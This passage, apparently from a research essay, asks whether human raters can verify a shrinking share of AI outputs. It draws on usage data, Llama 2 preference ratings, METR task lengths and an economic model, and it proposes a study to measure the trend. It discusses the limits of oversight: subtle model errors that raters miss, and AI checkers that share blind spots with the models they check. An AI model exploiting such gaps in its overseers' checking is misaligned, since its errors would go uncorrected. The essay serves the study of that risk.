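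### Harder outputs or a different mix

The verifiable fraction can fall because raters get worse at judging a given kind of output, or only because the mix of outputs changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that raters can verify 95% of routine outputs and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of outputs are routine, the verifiable fraction is 86% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5). If the mix then shifts to 60% routine and 40% hard, the fraction falls to 77%, even though raters are as good as before at verifying each type. If better tools also let raters verify 75% of hard outputs, the fraction rises to 87%.

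A reader who saw only the 86% and the 77% might conclude that models' errors had become harder to find. The 86% and the 87% alone would not show that both the work and the tools had changed a lot. Publishing the fraction for each kind of output alongside the mix would solve both problems, because readers could then work out that the fraction would have been 91% with the new tools and the old mix.

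### What people ask models to do

Developers have published more about the mix of requests than about the raters. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages by topic and purpose. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of messages in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mostly because existing users changed what they asked for. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

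Some of this is probably a move towards easier outputs, such as sports results, which anyone can check. But practical guidance includes workout plans and tutoring, where the user often can't judge the advice and there may be no single right answer. The topic of a message is also a poor guide to how hard the answer is to check, since "seeking information" covers both the weather and the choice of a health plan.

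Use of Claude seems to be moving in two directions. Anthropic's March usage report, *Learning curves* (2026), compared conversations on its chat website in November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The estimated schooling needed to understand what users wrote fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. These changes are small, and part of the shift came from students being on holiday. Meanwhile, programming was moving from the website to the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software.

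By June, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that sessions increasingly consist of long-running tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. People supervise Claude less closely in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in chat. The median chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, each of which gives the user a chance to notice a problem, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

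So the direction of the mix depends on the product. It also depends on how one weights outputs. In work-related conversations, Anthropic found that a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and that building an app uses more than three times as many. Weighted by tokens, one app therefore counts for at least 15 explanations. In a hypothetical mix of 90 explanations, 95% of them verifiable, and 10 apps, 50% of them verifiable, the verifiable fraction is 90.5% if each output counts once and about 67% if each app counts as 15 explanations. A developer could report a stable fraction per conversation while most of the text its model produced came from work that raters judge badly.

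The sum also requires the fraction of each kind that raters can verify, which usage data can't supply. Anthropic reports how often conversations succeed, and its January report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But Claude itself judges whether a conversation succeeded, so the reported success rate might fall because Claude made more errors or rise because it failed to detect them.

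Developers train on yet another population of prompts. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) says that raters wrote their own prompts, starting with simple ones and moving on to more complex ones as the model improved. For safety training, they concentrated on prompts meant to provoke bad answers. Developers deliberately make training prompts harder because a model learns nothing from requests it always handles well. Training prompts can therefore get harder while the prompts in ordinary use get easier. Judging whether RLHF still works requires the verifiable fraction for training prompts, while judging whether users can trust what they read requires the fraction for user prompts.

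### Near-ties in Llama 2's preference data

The same paper also has data on successive models, although the data are old. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and periodically replaced the model that wrote the answers with a better one. For each pair, raters said whether their preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* reports that the share of near-ties increased "dramatically" over the batches, while strong preferences became rarer, but it shows the shares only in a chart.

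This matters for training because near-ties carry little information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for near-ties, which is close to chance. Raters also agreed with each other less on similar pairs. If the trend continued, the model would learn less from each comparison, whatever the trend's cause.

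It is much less clear whether the trend has anything to do with verification. Meta attributes it to the later models writing pairs of equally good answers. That is plausible, and if it is right, a near-tie could be an accurate verdict. But raters gave the lowest rating both when they could see that the answers were equally good and when they couldn't tell which was better. The published data contain no ground truth, so we can't separate the two cases.

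Over those 14 weeks, raters also wrote harder prompts, and Meta kept adding new raters. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, so raters had more to read. Two answers can also be equally bad. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe.

A developer could find out at modest cost why the share of near-ties is growing by having specialists spend several hours on a random sample of them, without seeing the original ratings. If the specialists usually found an error in one answer that the rater had missed, the growth would be a sign that raters can verify less of what models produce. If the specialists also rated the answers about equal, it would be a sign that models have improved.

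Meta doesn't seem to have continued the series with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar four-level scale and says that Meta discarded pairs with similar answers before training. It doesn't report how many pairs Meta discarded from each batch, which would have been useful to know.

### Higher scores and longer tasks

Model scores come in much longer series than human verdicts. Burnham says GPQA, for example, was "only really saturated" in the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, and by then models had passed the specialists' scores. GPQA scores compare models' answers with ground truth and involve no raters, so they measure how often models are right but not how often people can tell that they are right.

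The verifiable fraction can rise even as a model's errors become harder to verify. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters can verify 95% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, the verifiable fraction is 84.5%. Now suppose a better model is right 95% of the time, but its errors are subtler, so raters can verify only 20% of its wrong answers. If they can still verify 95% of its correct answers, the fraction rises to about 91%.

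Users should mostly be pleased by this, since the share of answers that are wrong in a way raters can't identify has fallen from 12% to 4%. But it is bad for training, because raters could have corrected more than half of the old model's errors and can correct only a fifth of the new one's, so further feedback will do less to remove them. A trend in the overall verifiable fraction can therefore hide a decline in the share of errors raters can correct, which is what worries people about RLHF. Tracking the verifiable fraction among wrong outputs alone would be more informative.

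The length of the tasks that models can do has grown even faster than their exam scores. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR has since corrected recent values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and says its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

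Rating time hasn't grown as fast. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code in 2024, and GDPval's graders spent a little over an hour on each comparison in 2025. Fifty minutes is about 14 times as long as a person takes to do a GPT-4-sized task, and about a twentieth of the length of a 16-hour task.

Rating time matters because a rater can always check an answer by redoing the work. This is slow, but the rater doesn't need to know where errors might be. A rater with an hour could redo any task within GPT-4's range. By METR's figures, around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an hour was no longer enough to redo the longest tasks models could manage. Since then, raters with an hour have had to rely on judging answers to those tasks being quicker than producing them.

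Checking work is often much quicker than doing it. MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, gives a model a program's documentation and lets it run the program without seeing the code. The model then has to write a new program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, guesses that one task models can already do would take an experienced engineer several weeks, though he calls the guess extremely speculative. The original program has about 16,000 lines of code. Nobody could review that much in an hour, but a computer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

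A program can also score most of METR's tasks, which is how METR can measure so many models. The growth in task length is therefore good evidence about what models can do where checking is easy, but weak evidence about whether people can check the rest of what models produce. The growth is also in the longest tasks that models can manage, while the average task on Claude's chat website got slightly shorter.

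Work that only people can grade gives a different picture. The Remote Labor Index takes real freelance jobs and asks people whether a customer would have accepted the model's version. Burnham says the failures are still dramatic. Asked for a Superman logo, one model submitted an unrecognisable blob. Raters can easily spot that failure, but they would need more skill and time to notice a slightly wrong typeface in a competent logo. Burnham expects these judgments to get harder as models improve. This seems to me the best general reason to expect the verifiable fraction to shrink, because models usually go from obvious errors to subtle ones before they get the work right. But it implies a temporary dip for each kind of work rather than an endless decline, since a model that is nearly always right makes few errors of either sort.

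### An economic model of the verifiable share

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the most explicit argument for a long decline in the verifiable fraction. It defines a "verifiable share" of the work that AI does, based on what people can afford to check rather than what they judge correctly. The two are close enough for the argument to apply here.

The model lines up all tasks from the easiest to automate ($i = 0$) to the hardest ($i = 1$), and gives each one two costs:

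$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}.$$

The cost of having AI do a task, $c_A$, falls as computing power and knowledge $K$ grow. The cost of having a person verify the result, $c_H$, depends on the wage $w$, the stock of human experience $S$, and the time $t(i)$ before a mistake shows up, which may be milliseconds for a program or years for an investment. Firms use AI when $c_A$ is below $w$, and can afford to verify the result when $c_H$ is below a budget $B$, which means $t(i) < BS/w$.

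Suppose the truth takes longer to emerge on harder tasks, and people have the resources to verify only the easiest 40% of all tasks. When AI can do only the easiest 20%, people can verify everything it does. When it can do the easiest 80%, they can verify half of what it does, and when it can do every task, they can verify 40%. In the core model, then, better AI alone lowers the share of its work that people can verify until it reaches the share of all tasks they have the resources to verify.

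Going lower requires people to lose experience. In the model, experience grows with time spent doing measurable work ($T_m$) or practising in simulations ($T_{sim}$), and decays at a rate $\delta$, so it settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{\delta}.$$

If AI takes over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, $T_m$ falls, fewer people become experts, and verification becomes more expensive. Halving the total practice in the invented case would halve $S^*$ and cut the share from 40% to 20%. The share reaches zero only if nobody does or practises the work.

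Two of these assumptions look too pessimistic. The equation assumes that raters gain no experience from checking AI's work, although a rater who later learns which verdicts were wrong would surely improve. The model also includes the whole wait until the truth emerges in the cost of checking. That fits a new drug, but a reviewer can find an arithmetic mistake in an investment memo on the day it arrives. The core model's assumption of fixed wages, by contrast, may be too optimistic. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, and more experienced verifiers then make checking more expensive rather than cheaper.

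The claim that AI will end up "forcing the verifiable share to zero" comes from a separate argument about volume. On this argument, AI can produce without limit but people have a fixed number of hours, so the share of AI's work that anyone oversees must shrink towards zero. This is hard to dispute as a claim about how much people will verify, but RLHF depends on how much they could verify. A developer whose models produce a million times as many outputs can still send raters the same number as before, and the training depends on how often raters judge those outputs correctly.

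### What could raise it

Catalini and colleagues don't treat the decline as inevitable. In their model, people can verify more if firms bear the cost of AI's mistakes and so set larger budgets for checking, if learners practise in simulations, or if better records reveal errors sooner. They also point to work that people can verify without understanding how the AI did it, such as mathematical proofs. Computers have already verified some proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

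They are much more suspicious of using AI to verify AI. If the checker shares the blind spots of the model it checks, the measured verifiable share can stay stable while undetected errors accumulate. They represent this with a large penalty for shared mistakes, which they assumed rather than estimated. The evidence is mixed. The DeepFact specialists caught many more planted errors after seeing an AI's reasons. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the creators of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell ChemCrow's correct results from its flawed ones.

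Ding and colleagues also show that verification depends heavily on what is released with a system's answer. Of the 24 systems they examined that carry out parts of scientific research, 20 (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. These figures cover public systems at one point in time, so they don't show a trend. Some outputs that raters can't verify today may be unverifiable only because nobody saved the records. That is encouraging in one way, because keeping a log takes no new science. The Robot Scientist, an automated laboratory in the 2000s, recorded its hypotheses and evidence in a form that others could audit.

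Tests, proofs and records do little to help raters verify work such as policy advice, so the verifiable fraction could rise in some fields while it falls in others.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers can measure a trend without waiting several years, because developers keep old models. A researcher could give the same new requests to four models released about a year apart and have today's raters judge all the answers together, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. Any difference between models then can't come from a change in the raters, the tools or the mix of requests.

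The researcher would start with requests whose answers a computer can check, such as programs with extensive hidden tests, or mathematical statements that someone has proved or disproved in Lean but not published. The requests should be newer than the newest model, so that none of the models has trained on them. Raters would have an hour per answer and no access to the hidden results, and they would have to say what is wrong with any answer they reject. A second group of raters could judge the same answers with AI help, which would show whether better tools make up for subtler errors.

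The quantity to track is the share of wrong answers that raters can verify. Suppose it is 60% for one model and 50% for a later one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384$$

wrong answers from each model, if it were possible to tell for certain which ones are verifiable.

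A single rating can't establish that an answer is verifiable, because a rater can be right by chance, so each answer needs several ratings. Suppose five people rate each answer, and the researcher counts it as verifiable if at least four are right. If raters are right 95% of the time on verifiable answers and 50% of the time on the others, this rule accepts 98% of the verifiable answers but also 19% of the rest. For two models with true verifiable shares of 60% and 50%, it would give 66% and 58%. The measured gap is then 8 points instead of 10, and the number of wrong answers needed to detect it rises to about 590 per model.

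Finding enough errors may be the hardest part. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has to answer about 5,900 requests to produce 590 errors, and one that is wrong 2% of the time has to answer 29,500, so the task gets harder as models improve. Checking this many answers is feasible for a computer but not for specialists.

Raters should see as many correct answers as wrong ones, so that the study also measures false alarms. So many errors would probably make raters more alert than usual, but equally so for every model. With 1,180 answers from each of four models, five ratings per answer and an hour per rating, the study would take 23,600 hours. QEDBench, already a large project, took over 1,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the ratings would cost about $2.4 million for one kind of work, and adding the group with AI help would double the cost. The host of Epoch AI's podcast mentioned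 benchmarks that already cost millions of dollars to build, so a developer could afford the study. A researcher with less money could look only for a fall of 20 points, which needs about 150 wrong answers per model and 6,000 hours.

If the share fell steadily from the oldest model to the newest, later models' errors would be harder for people to find. The researcher could then combine the results with each year's usage data to see how much the changing mix of uses raises or lowers the share.

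For legal advice or market forecasts, the researcher could instead give a panel of specialists unlimited time and count the answers they still couldn't judge. This count wouldn't measure the verifiable fraction, because the panel might misjudge some of the other answers. But if it kept rising from one model to the next, with the same requests and the same panel, the increase would be hard to explain unless the answers were getting harder to check.
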